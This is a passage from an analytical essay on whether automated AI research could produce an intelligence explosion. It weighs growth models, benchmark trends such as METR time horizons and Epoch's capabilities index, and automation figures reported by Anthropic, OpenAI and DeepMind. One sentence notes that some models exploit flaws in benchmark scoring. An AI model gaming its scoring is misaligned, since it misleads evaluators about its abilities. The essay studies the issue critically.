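A mathematical singularity occurs only if this total is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the total is 1, so the curve becomes vertical after one unit of time. If f(A) = A, growth is exponential and the total is infinite.

When f(A) = A log A, the solution, A₀^(e^t), outgrows every exponential, but the integral is still infinite, so A never reaches a vertical asymptote. Ord suggests that if A is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as the others share their results, total progress could be proportional to A log A. He admits it would take some luck for research to follow this equation exactly.

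None of these models reaches infinity in finite time once we allow for the time it takes to build each generation of systems. The equations above treat improvement as continuous, with each gain immediately contributing to the next, but in practice somebody or something has to design, train and deploy the next system. If this always takes at least three months, there can be at most four rounds in a year. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so the total after a year is also finite. An equation that produces a vertical asymptote in continuous time instead produces a series of increasingly large steps.

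A singularity requires generation times to shrink so fast that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AIs would take over the work of making computers faster. Faster computers would speed up the AIs too, so if one doubling of speed took two years, the next would take one year, then six months, and so on. The whole infinite series would take four years. When generation times shrink like this, the gain per generation hardly matters, and adding the same fixed amount each time would be enough. Real chip factories don't shrink their schedules towards zero, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time needed for any important part of AI development could shrink that way.

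None of this rules out an intelligence explosion that compresses years of progress into months. As Ord points out, progress could become ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve.

### Self-sustaining acceleration before full automation

So far AI has done all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could sustain itself while people still do part of it. Their condition multiplies three quantities together:

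1. The returns to research effort, r.
2. How much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when its software improves.

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even when human labour and compute stop growing. If it is below 1, each gain leads to a smaller one and progress slows. At exactly 1, growth is exponential.

They set r at about 1, since software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so each additional point has to raise research productivity by about 15% for the product to reach 1.

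They then compare this with what the companies have reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. There was little sign then that AI sped up engineers at all, but Anthropic's engineers later estimated a fourfold uplift. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which brings the product to roughly 0.6. Reaching 15% per point over the same 16 points would have required an uplift of more than ninefold.

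In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged that self-sustaining acceleration had not begun. Their figure of 9% is probably too high as an average, since they think engineers overstate their uplift, and writing code is only part of research. But the latest points may help researchers more than the earlier ones did. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped them far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and an average over 18 months would hide a recent jump. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence on how research effort responds to capability, so the threshold is more useful for organising future measurements than for judging whether acceleration has already begun.

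### Diminishing returns and Thorstad's objection

The growth models can also help weigh Thorstad's objection that research usually yields less and less for the same effort, as it has with new drugs. He thinks anyone who expects a long run of self-improvement needs strong evidence for it.

The usual answer is that the equation already accounts for diminishing returns through β. New drugs don't add researchers, so in medicine nothing offsets the growing difficulty of discovery, whereas automated AI research does produce more researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues on this basis that feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. Thorstad's examples show that β is above zero, but they would rule out an explosion only if they showed that β is greater than λ.

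I would be wrong, however, to treat this as a full reply.

The answer works only if r stays above 1 for a long time. In the worked example, software has to become about 360 times as efficient before progress is ten times as fast. Improvements of that size do happen. Cunningham and colleagues note that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. But companies also multiplied their staff and chips in those years, so the record doesn't show how much software could improve without more of either. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, and that nobody knows how far away those limits are. Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is therefore reasonable, and the existing estimates of r don't meet it, though they do show that diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion.

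### Compute for experiments

Automated research would still need chips to test ideas, and how much this would slow it depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expresses this as σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If σ is above 1, labour can stand in for compute, and an explosion occurs under the familiar condition that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of compute caps research effort. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves.

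They estimated σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate came from how the companies' mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. When they measured compute in the ordinary way, σ was 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. They then measured it by how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments have become more expensive as models have grown, and on this measure σ was −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers don't help unless the company can also run more experiments.

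The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, nine times as much as the final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio matters only if the true ratio changed over time, and nobody knows whether it did.

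Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments to large models, and that AI might learn to do it better. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind leaves the condition for an explosion unchanged. Extrapolation would have to keep improving to change that condition.

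In a possible middle case, labour can replace compute only at a steady discount. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this would cut their estimates of r by two-thirds, putting all of them below 1.

Yet a bottleneck can allow a very large speed-up before it binds. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case in which compute and labour are mild complements, with σ a little above 0.8. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could then speed up software progress only about 30-fold, but that is still a year of progress in 12 days. Replying to a comment on the post, Davidson agreed that the true limit may be higher, because the ratio of labour to compute has varied enormously in the past without either one halting research. He added that this argument is weaker if progress depends on the number of experiments near full size.

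### Tasks that resist automation

Another weakness of the standard model is that it treats many mediocre researchers as a substitute for one brilliant one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that by this logic, enough first-year students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He replaces the single quantity A with two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

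An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do limit progress. Capability gains alone spread the same chips over more tasks, so the automated workforce doesn't grow. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every task, but an explosion can still occur if the human share shrinks fast enough.

Tadepalli measures that by combining METR's time horizons with the lengths of the 96 tasks behind them, and finds that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. He estimates the returns on the capability side at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), where anything above 1 is enough. His estimate for efficiency is only 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, but he warns against reading this as the probability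 of an explosion.

Hard-to-automate tasks surprisingly look like the smaller obstacle. This result assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. But deciding which of two experimental results to trust may take a scientist ten minutes and still be harder for AI than ten hours of coding. The efficiency estimate is also generous, because Tadepalli counts only staff as the research input. Adding compute with Ho and Whitfill's weights lowers it from 1.07 to about 0.8. Tadepalli's simulations may be most useful for showing that efficiency progress is what to measure next. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

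### Long training runs

Training a frontier model can take three months or more. In the worked example, the third doubling of software already takes less time than that, and the ninth takes about two weeks. To keep up that pace, each new model would have to bring several doublings at once, or laboratories would need ways to improve AI without training a new model from scratch.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could repeatedly give the same model further training, and that more efficient methods would shorten each training run, though they say nobody knows how far this can go. Ord is doubtful about the fastest loops, in which an agent rewrites the code around its own model in seconds. That code accounts for only a small part of the system's performance, so the gains would probably run out quickly.

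A reader of Ryan Greenblatt's post *Full automation of AI R&D probably yields a large speed up* raised the more basic doubt that AI might automate all research and still be no faster than people. This could happen if research depends on learning one difficult thing after another, because today's language models acquire deep skills only when a company trains a new version. Another participant replied that AI that could carry out all of today's methods could probably find better ones, including ways to learn faster. Neither had data, and they disagreed about whether faster learning requires ordinary engineering or a breakthrough that could take many years.

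### What an observer would see

In a one-off speed-up, progress jumps and then slows. The standard model predicts this if AI takes over research while r is below 1 and the stock of chips stays fixed. The jump could be large, because the automated workforce would be enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems, OpenAI's computers could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers. In a scenario that falls just short of a runaway process, Greenblatt finds a little over two years' worth of progress in the first year after full automation. After the jump, each doubling would take longer than the last, by about 15% if λ is 0.8 and β is 1.

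If compute keeps growing, progress can also settle at a higher speed without running away. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* shows why a feedback loop too weak to run away still helps. If each software improvement leads to another half its size, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which comes to 2, so the loop doubles the pace. Davidson's quick best guess, which also allows for a faster-growing research workforce, is that software progress would become 3.3 times as fast and AI progress as a whole 2.1 times as fast. Doubling times would fall and then stay at their new level as long as compute kept growing at the same rate.

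In continuing acceleration, doubling times keep getting shorter from one generation of models to the next, even if compute grows more slowly. The early months look much the same whether the pace later falls back, levels off or keeps climbing, because in each case it rises as AI takes over more of the work. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This growth is faster than exponential, but it would never reach a singularity if the pattern continued. He concludes that without strong assumptions about the growth equation, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

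Generation times are another clue, and Ord suggests that governments might require frontier laboratories to report them. He expects the acceleration to last as long as AI keeps shortening the loop from human speed towards machine speed. Once the loop can't get any shorter, he thinks growth may well become exponential again, at a much higher rate, until AI approaches some upper limit and progress levels off.

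## Trends in benchmark scores

Testing whether doubling times are shrinking requires a measure of capability. Most of the public argument relies on two measures, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon. They are relevant mainly to the acceleration test of whether capability is growing faster than its earlier trend.

### How an index combines many benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years. At first every model scores near zero, and later the best models all score near 100%, so the scores no longer separate them. Epoch AI gets around this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. The method resembles the one examiners use to compare students who sat different papers, and it rests on one equation:

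score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model two units above that level scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%.

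A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by searching for the set of values that best reproduces all the scores at once. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so Epoch AI can compare a model from 2022 with one from 2026 even if no single benchmark suits both. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and notes that the typical model has results on only a minority of the benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

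### How METR fits a time horizon

A time horizon has a more familiar unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions that take a few seconds to software projects that take about 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of them and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, the researchers fitted this curve:

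probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and the probability of success is 50%, so the horizon is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. A model with a horizon of two hours might succeed on 73% of one-hour tasks and 27% of four-hour tasks.

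The time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long an AI agent can work by itself, and agents usually finish faster than people. At the 50% horizon, an agent's chance of success still varies from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon considerably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's drops from 59 minutes at 50% to about 15 minutes at 80%.

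### The bend of 2024

Both measures began rising faster in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before.

Kwa and colleagues originally found that time horizons doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, among models released between 2019 and early 2025. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months, but there were too few of them for a reliable estimate. After METR added longer tasks and more models, *METR Time Horizons* reported a doubling time of four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for those from 2025 alone. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 a year, and one of three and a half months multiplies it by more than ten.

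Epoch AI estimates that progress in METR's data accelerated by only 40%, starting in October 2024. The difference probably comes partly from which periods each analysis compares.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested what kind of bend this was by fitting eight curves to the early part of the data and checking how well each predicted the next six months. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. Three of four measures showed an acceleration: the index, the logarithm of the time horizon and a combination of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

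Scores on the fourth measure, a coding benchmark called WeirdML, fit a single straight line. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained for. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in slope.

Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted the data almost as well as the pair of lines. The scores therefore cannot show whether progress moved to a new, constant speed or was still accelerating, the distinction that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

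AI labour is unlikely to have caused the 2024 bend, because the models of the time could do so little. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) gives a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. If AI has begun to speed up its own development, there should be a second, later bend.

Epoch AI's public index doesn't clearly show an acceleration. Among the listed models released up to June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro has the highest score at 161.3, just ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 161.0. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, the index rose 20 points in under 14 months, or about 18 points a year. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, it rose 11 points in eight and a half months, or about 16 points a year. Given the uncertainty in GPT-5.5 Pro's score alone, the more recent rate could be anywhere from 12 to 29 points a year, which is compatible with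 either a slowdown or a substantial acceleration.

### The Mythos Preview jump

A second bend seemed to arrive on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, AECI, which includes internal benchmarks. Its models had been following a straight line on this scale, and Mythos Preview landed well above it. Anthropic measured the change by fitting one slope up to a chosen model and another slope after it. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the results for two choices of model:

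| Model at which the line breaks | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28-fold |

Both rows use the same scores. Breaking the line at Opus 4.6 leaves only two months of data after the break, so a single new model determines the slope. Breaking it at Opus 4.5 spreads the jump over four and a half months.

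The slope also depends heavily on the date of the announcement. Forecasting AI Futures reads the scores off Anthropic's chart as roughly 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. Eight points in two months is 48 points a year, about three times the old pace. Anthropic's fitted slope is higher, so these readings are only approximate. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the pace would have been 24 points a year, or one and a half times the old one.

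An analyst who chooses where the trend breaks after seeing the scores can make the speed-up look larger or smaller, so the acceleration test requires a scale fixed in advance and a speed-up that lasts for several releases. Anthropic said it did not know whether the new slope would continue. Nine days later it released Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend line. This is only weak evidence that the jump was a one-off, because Mythos Preview apparently belongs to a larger class of model.

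Forecasting AI Futures converted the AECI scores into time horizons and got 87 hours for Mythos Preview. If that horizon doubled every month, AI would by the end of 2026 be completing tasks that take people more than five working years. The article presents this extrapolation as a thought experiment and describes the jump in scores as more likely to be an outlier.

METR itself measured the horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The extrapolated 87 hours is above that interval. METR had put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February, and doubling every three and a half months would have raised that to about 18 hours by April. So Mythos Preview's horizon is close to the existing trend. But METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a much larger jump might not have shown up.

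### Why the choice of scale matters

Even a perfectly chosen break point would leave the problem of scale. Suppose three models, released a year apart, answer 50%, 73% and 88% of the questions on a benchmark. The same results can look like three different trends:

| Scale | First model | Second model | Third model | First gain | Second gain | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 50 | 73 | 88 | 23 | 15 | Slowing down |
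| Logarithm of the odds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Steady |
| Odds of a correct answer | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.7 | 4.7 | Speeding up |

Epoch AI's index uses a logistic curve, so its scale is the logarithm of the odds. Lewis argues that the choice of curve determines the distances between models. Other curves can fit benchmark scores just as well but would give different distances. Unlike a metre or a kilogram, a point on the index has no natural size.

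Time horizons have a real unit, but Lewis shows that treating hours as amounts of capability leads to odd conclusions. METR estimates a time horizon of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. In minutes, the step between them is larger than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5, although it is only 1.3 doublings.

Successive doublings of the time horizon aren't equally difficult either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount each time task length doubles. They found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute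 that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same pattern as those already tested.

Some comparisons stay the same under any change of scale that keeps the models in the same order. These include which model is better and how far one company is behind another in time. If a company reaches in June the score that its rival reached in January, it is five months behind on every such scale.

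A sudden break in the trend also remains when scores are converted to a new scale, as long as that scale is smooth. If the speed of progress doubles overnight, it also doubles on the new scale, because the conversion stretches progress just before and just after the break equally. But researchers have only a handful of models released months apart. Over gaps that long, the stretching can differ from one end to the other, so a gentle acceleration on one scale can disappear on another.

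Lewis suspects that the scales are not smooth. METR's shortest tasks, about a quarter of the total, come from a different collection than most of the others. If success on the longer tasks depends more sharply on capability, steady progress will look faster once models start to attempt them. The benchmarks in Epoch AI's index that date from 2024 or later also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones, and many of them test the kind of reasoning that reasoning models do well. The two measures may therefore share a flaw, which would make their agreement about 2024 weaker evidence than it seems. WeirdML showed no bend, which is as consistent with this explanation as with Epoch AI's.

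Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and one result in the original METR paper counts against it. When Kwa and colleagues left out the shortest tasks, horizons still doubled about every six months across the models of 2023 and 2024, and about every three months across those of 2024 alone. The join between short and long tasks can't explain that difference, although the difference is based on very few models.

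Errors in the human timings appear to affect the trend less than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons after allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that nobody had completed under timed conditions. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic timing error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The analysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

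### Rival explanations of a bend

Suppose that a bend is real and not a product of the scale. It could still have many causes other than AI labour.

The leading explanation for the faster progress in 2024 is reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial, error and reward. Companies had been using little of their compute for it, so they could increase the amount quickly. *METR Time Horizons* argues that this can't last, because once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. The article predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Companies also began to let models use more compute on each question, which raises scores without further training.

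Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* favours chance or an unusually large training run as the explanation for Mythos Preview's scores. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Such a leap in size brings future progress forward, but a company can't repeat it every two months. However, Forecasting AI Futures cites a guess that the training run used about 10²⁷ calculations, which is roughly in line with the long-term trend in compute.

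Todd also points out that Anthropic had been behind on the index and may simply have caught up. Epoch AI's later scores support this. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 was almost four points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 was level with the leader. Anthropic's models gained about 14 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, then about 21 a year up to Fable 5. The best score from any company did not speed up in the same way, so acceleration at one company is not enough to show that the whole field is accelerating.

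In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus credits much of the recent improvement to the tools around the models, such as programs that run and check code. Such tools would make the systems more capable, but those gains would be little evidence of whether the models themselves are improving faster. Anthropic interviewed the people who had worked on Mythos Preview and concluded that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". It gave external reviewers more detail but did not publish it because it considers the research sensitive, so most outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

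Benchmark scores can't show which of these explanations is right. A laboratory that triples its number of chips and one that adds no chips but hands its experiments to AI agents could get the same scores, though only the second would pass the attribution test. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know how many people and chips each laboratory had, what work the AI did, and how fast the laboratory would have progressed without it. Scores are also a poor guide to whether an acceleration is self-sustaining, because a curve that depends on adding ever more chips looks the same as one that would continue without additional chips.

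### What the tasks leave out

Benchmarks are also becoming too easy to measure the best models. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left too few failures to show where its limit was. METR's interval for its time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. Saturation can hide an acceleration or create the appearance of one. Marcus notes that models still have plenty of room to improve on these tasks if the required success rate is 80% or 95% instead of 50%.

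METR responded in November with an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at work that requires judgement. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

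This weakness is hard to see in most benchmarks because a program has to be able to grade the answers. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the resulting tasks are unrealistic because they involve no other people, seldom limit resources and rarely punish mistakes. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the problem by giving tasks a point for each of 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals. Their longer tasks averaged 3.2 points, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, which is somewhat reassuring about the trend, but no task scored above 8.

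The same bias affects training, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Companies have therefore improved their models most on the kind of task that benchmarks contain. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found, mostly in programming and mathematics, may not extend to other work. Companies may also tune their models to particular benchmarks, and Forecasting AI Futures raises this possibility for the internal benchmarks in AECI. Some models exploit flaws in the scoring, so METR has people review suspicious runs.

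This matters for an intelligence explosion because AI research includes work that no program can grade, such as choosing a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that companies' records of real work show slower growth and much shorter horizons than the benchmarks imply.

### Models missing from public data

Public trends cover only released models that somebody has tested. METR says its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it had no time horizons for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7. The larger gap is unreleased models that companies use internally. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that the public models alone could support the view that Mythos Preview was a single step up with no change in the pace afterwards, but he thinks the unreleased models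 rule that out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, in an investigation inside Anthropic that included unreleased models, estimated that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

Release dates can distort the public trend in either direction. If a company starts to hold its best models back for longer, its public scores will rise more slowly than its research is advancing. If it cuts the delay before release from six months to two, four extra months of progress will appear in its public scores, and the curve will bend upwards even though its research has not sped up.

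## Company records and staff reports

Companies' own records are more direct evidence than benchmark scores of how much of the work of building models AI has taken over, and in 2026 the companies began to publish some of these records. But most of the published figures measure code, running time or opinions, and estimating the pace of progress from any of these requires several further assumptions.

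### Anthropic: code and "leading"

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The share had risen to over 90% by September, Infobae reported in October, citing a securities filing.

The share of code written by Claude soon stops being informative, because output can multiply while the share barely changes. Suppose engineers keep typing as much code as before and Claude writes the rest. Total output is then five times its old level when Claude's share is 80%, ten times at 90% and fifty times at 98%.

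Code per engineer doesn't have this ceiling. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic also gives the baseline as 2021–2025 in one place, but this makes little difference because output per engineer was flat until 2025. In the third quarter, daily code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level, according to the securities filing.

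That is more than a fivefold rise in three months. METR estimated that Anthropic's capability index was meanwhile rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, so 45 times the code did not make the company's models improve 45 times as fast. Anthropic had already conceded that the earlier figure of eight was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

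The company also has some evidence on quality. It had a Claude model judge whether Claude Code sessions succeeded without correction from the user. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Many staff, though not all, thought Claude's code had been worse than human code in late 2025 and was about as good by mid-2026.

Anthropic also tested research judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A second Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared their answers with what the researcher had done. The judge rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. As Anthropic points out, these moments were chosen because the researcher's choice was known to be poor, so the result doesn't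 mean that Claude has better judgement than a researcher. The rise from one model to the next is more informative, though the judge may prefer suggestions that resemble its own.

In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, which had divided a frontier company's work into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far AI automates each one. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, where Anthropic says AI "leads", it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it finds the problem, solves it and deploys the solution without human involvement.

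Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but none was at level 5, so by Anthropic's own account the work does not pass the test of autonomous recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic's own models produced the ratings from Slack messages and other internal documents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a tool for outsiders, but outsiders cannot repeat the exercise without those documents. The records may also be biased, because an agent logs everything it does, while a researcher who decides to drop a project on the walk home may leave only one line in a chat. The boundary between "close direction" and "a high-level prompt" is also vague enough that a slightly more generous rater could move a lot of work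 from one category to the other. The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large for these problems to explain away, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

Even a perfectly accurate rating would measure who does the work, not how fast it gets done. A laboratory could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and advance no faster if those tasks had not been slowing its progress.

### OpenAI: agents at work

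OpenAI counted what its researchers use. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 hours for every hour its people worked. Until June, the agents had run for fewer hours in total than the people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

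These are measures of input. An agent that runs for eight hours counts as one workday whether it fixes the bug or not, and a researcher can triple the figure by starting three agents on the same problem. The number of experiments per experimenter is a more direct measure of research, and in August it was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly since 2025, so some of the increase would presumably have happened anyway.

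OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of tasks and found that every kind of work had grown since January, with notable increases in technical help and experiment monitoring. High-level planning remained a very small part of the work. Agents also succeeded more often, but people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

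Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. These declines don't show how good the agents' answers were, but they suggest that the agents had removed a real delay and saved time for the people who used to answer.

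OpenAI does not convert any of this into a rate of progress. It believes agents are "meaningfully accelerating" research but expects the overall pace to lag behind its figures, because the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

### Google DeepMind: two accounts

Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

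Koray Kavukcuoglu, by then the laboratory's chief, gave a different account a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported.

Both accounts could be true, since a company may need AI labour just to stay on its old trend. Things may also have changed between the October report's data collection and the interview. Still, the report is the better evidence until Google publishes something newer, because it rests on measurements rather than one executive's impression.

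AI writes most of the code at both this company and Anthropic, yet one of them reports no significant speed-up. A high share of AI-written code is therefore not enough to show that work has become much faster.

### From code to researcher uplift

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much more research a person gets done with eight times the code, which is Anthropic's figure. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

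The simplest version treats research as a product of two ingredients, code and everything else (thinking, reading, planning, talking to colleagues):

research output = code^β × everything else^(1−β)

Here β is the weight of coding in research, which Kwa takes to be the share of their time that researchers spent on it before AI. It has nothing to do with the β of the growth models. If code rises by a factor of M while everything else stays the same, the researcher's uplift is

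U = M^β

With M = 8 and a weight of one third, U = 8^(1/3) = 2, so eight times the code makes a researcher twice as productive. Kwa uses a weight of one half because it is about the median of what colleagues find reasonable. That gives U = 2.83, while a weight of one quarter gives 1.7.

The formula assumes that code is a moderately good substitute for other work, but Kwa finds that the uplift hardly changes under other assumptions. If code is a poor substitute for thinking, researchers spend less of their time coding as it gets easier. For them to produce eight times the code anyway, AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive, which frees so much time for thinking that the uplift is still 2.75. If code is a good substitute for other work, researchers shift their time into coding, so a much smaller gain per hour is enough to explain the eightfold rise, and the uplift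 is again just under 3.

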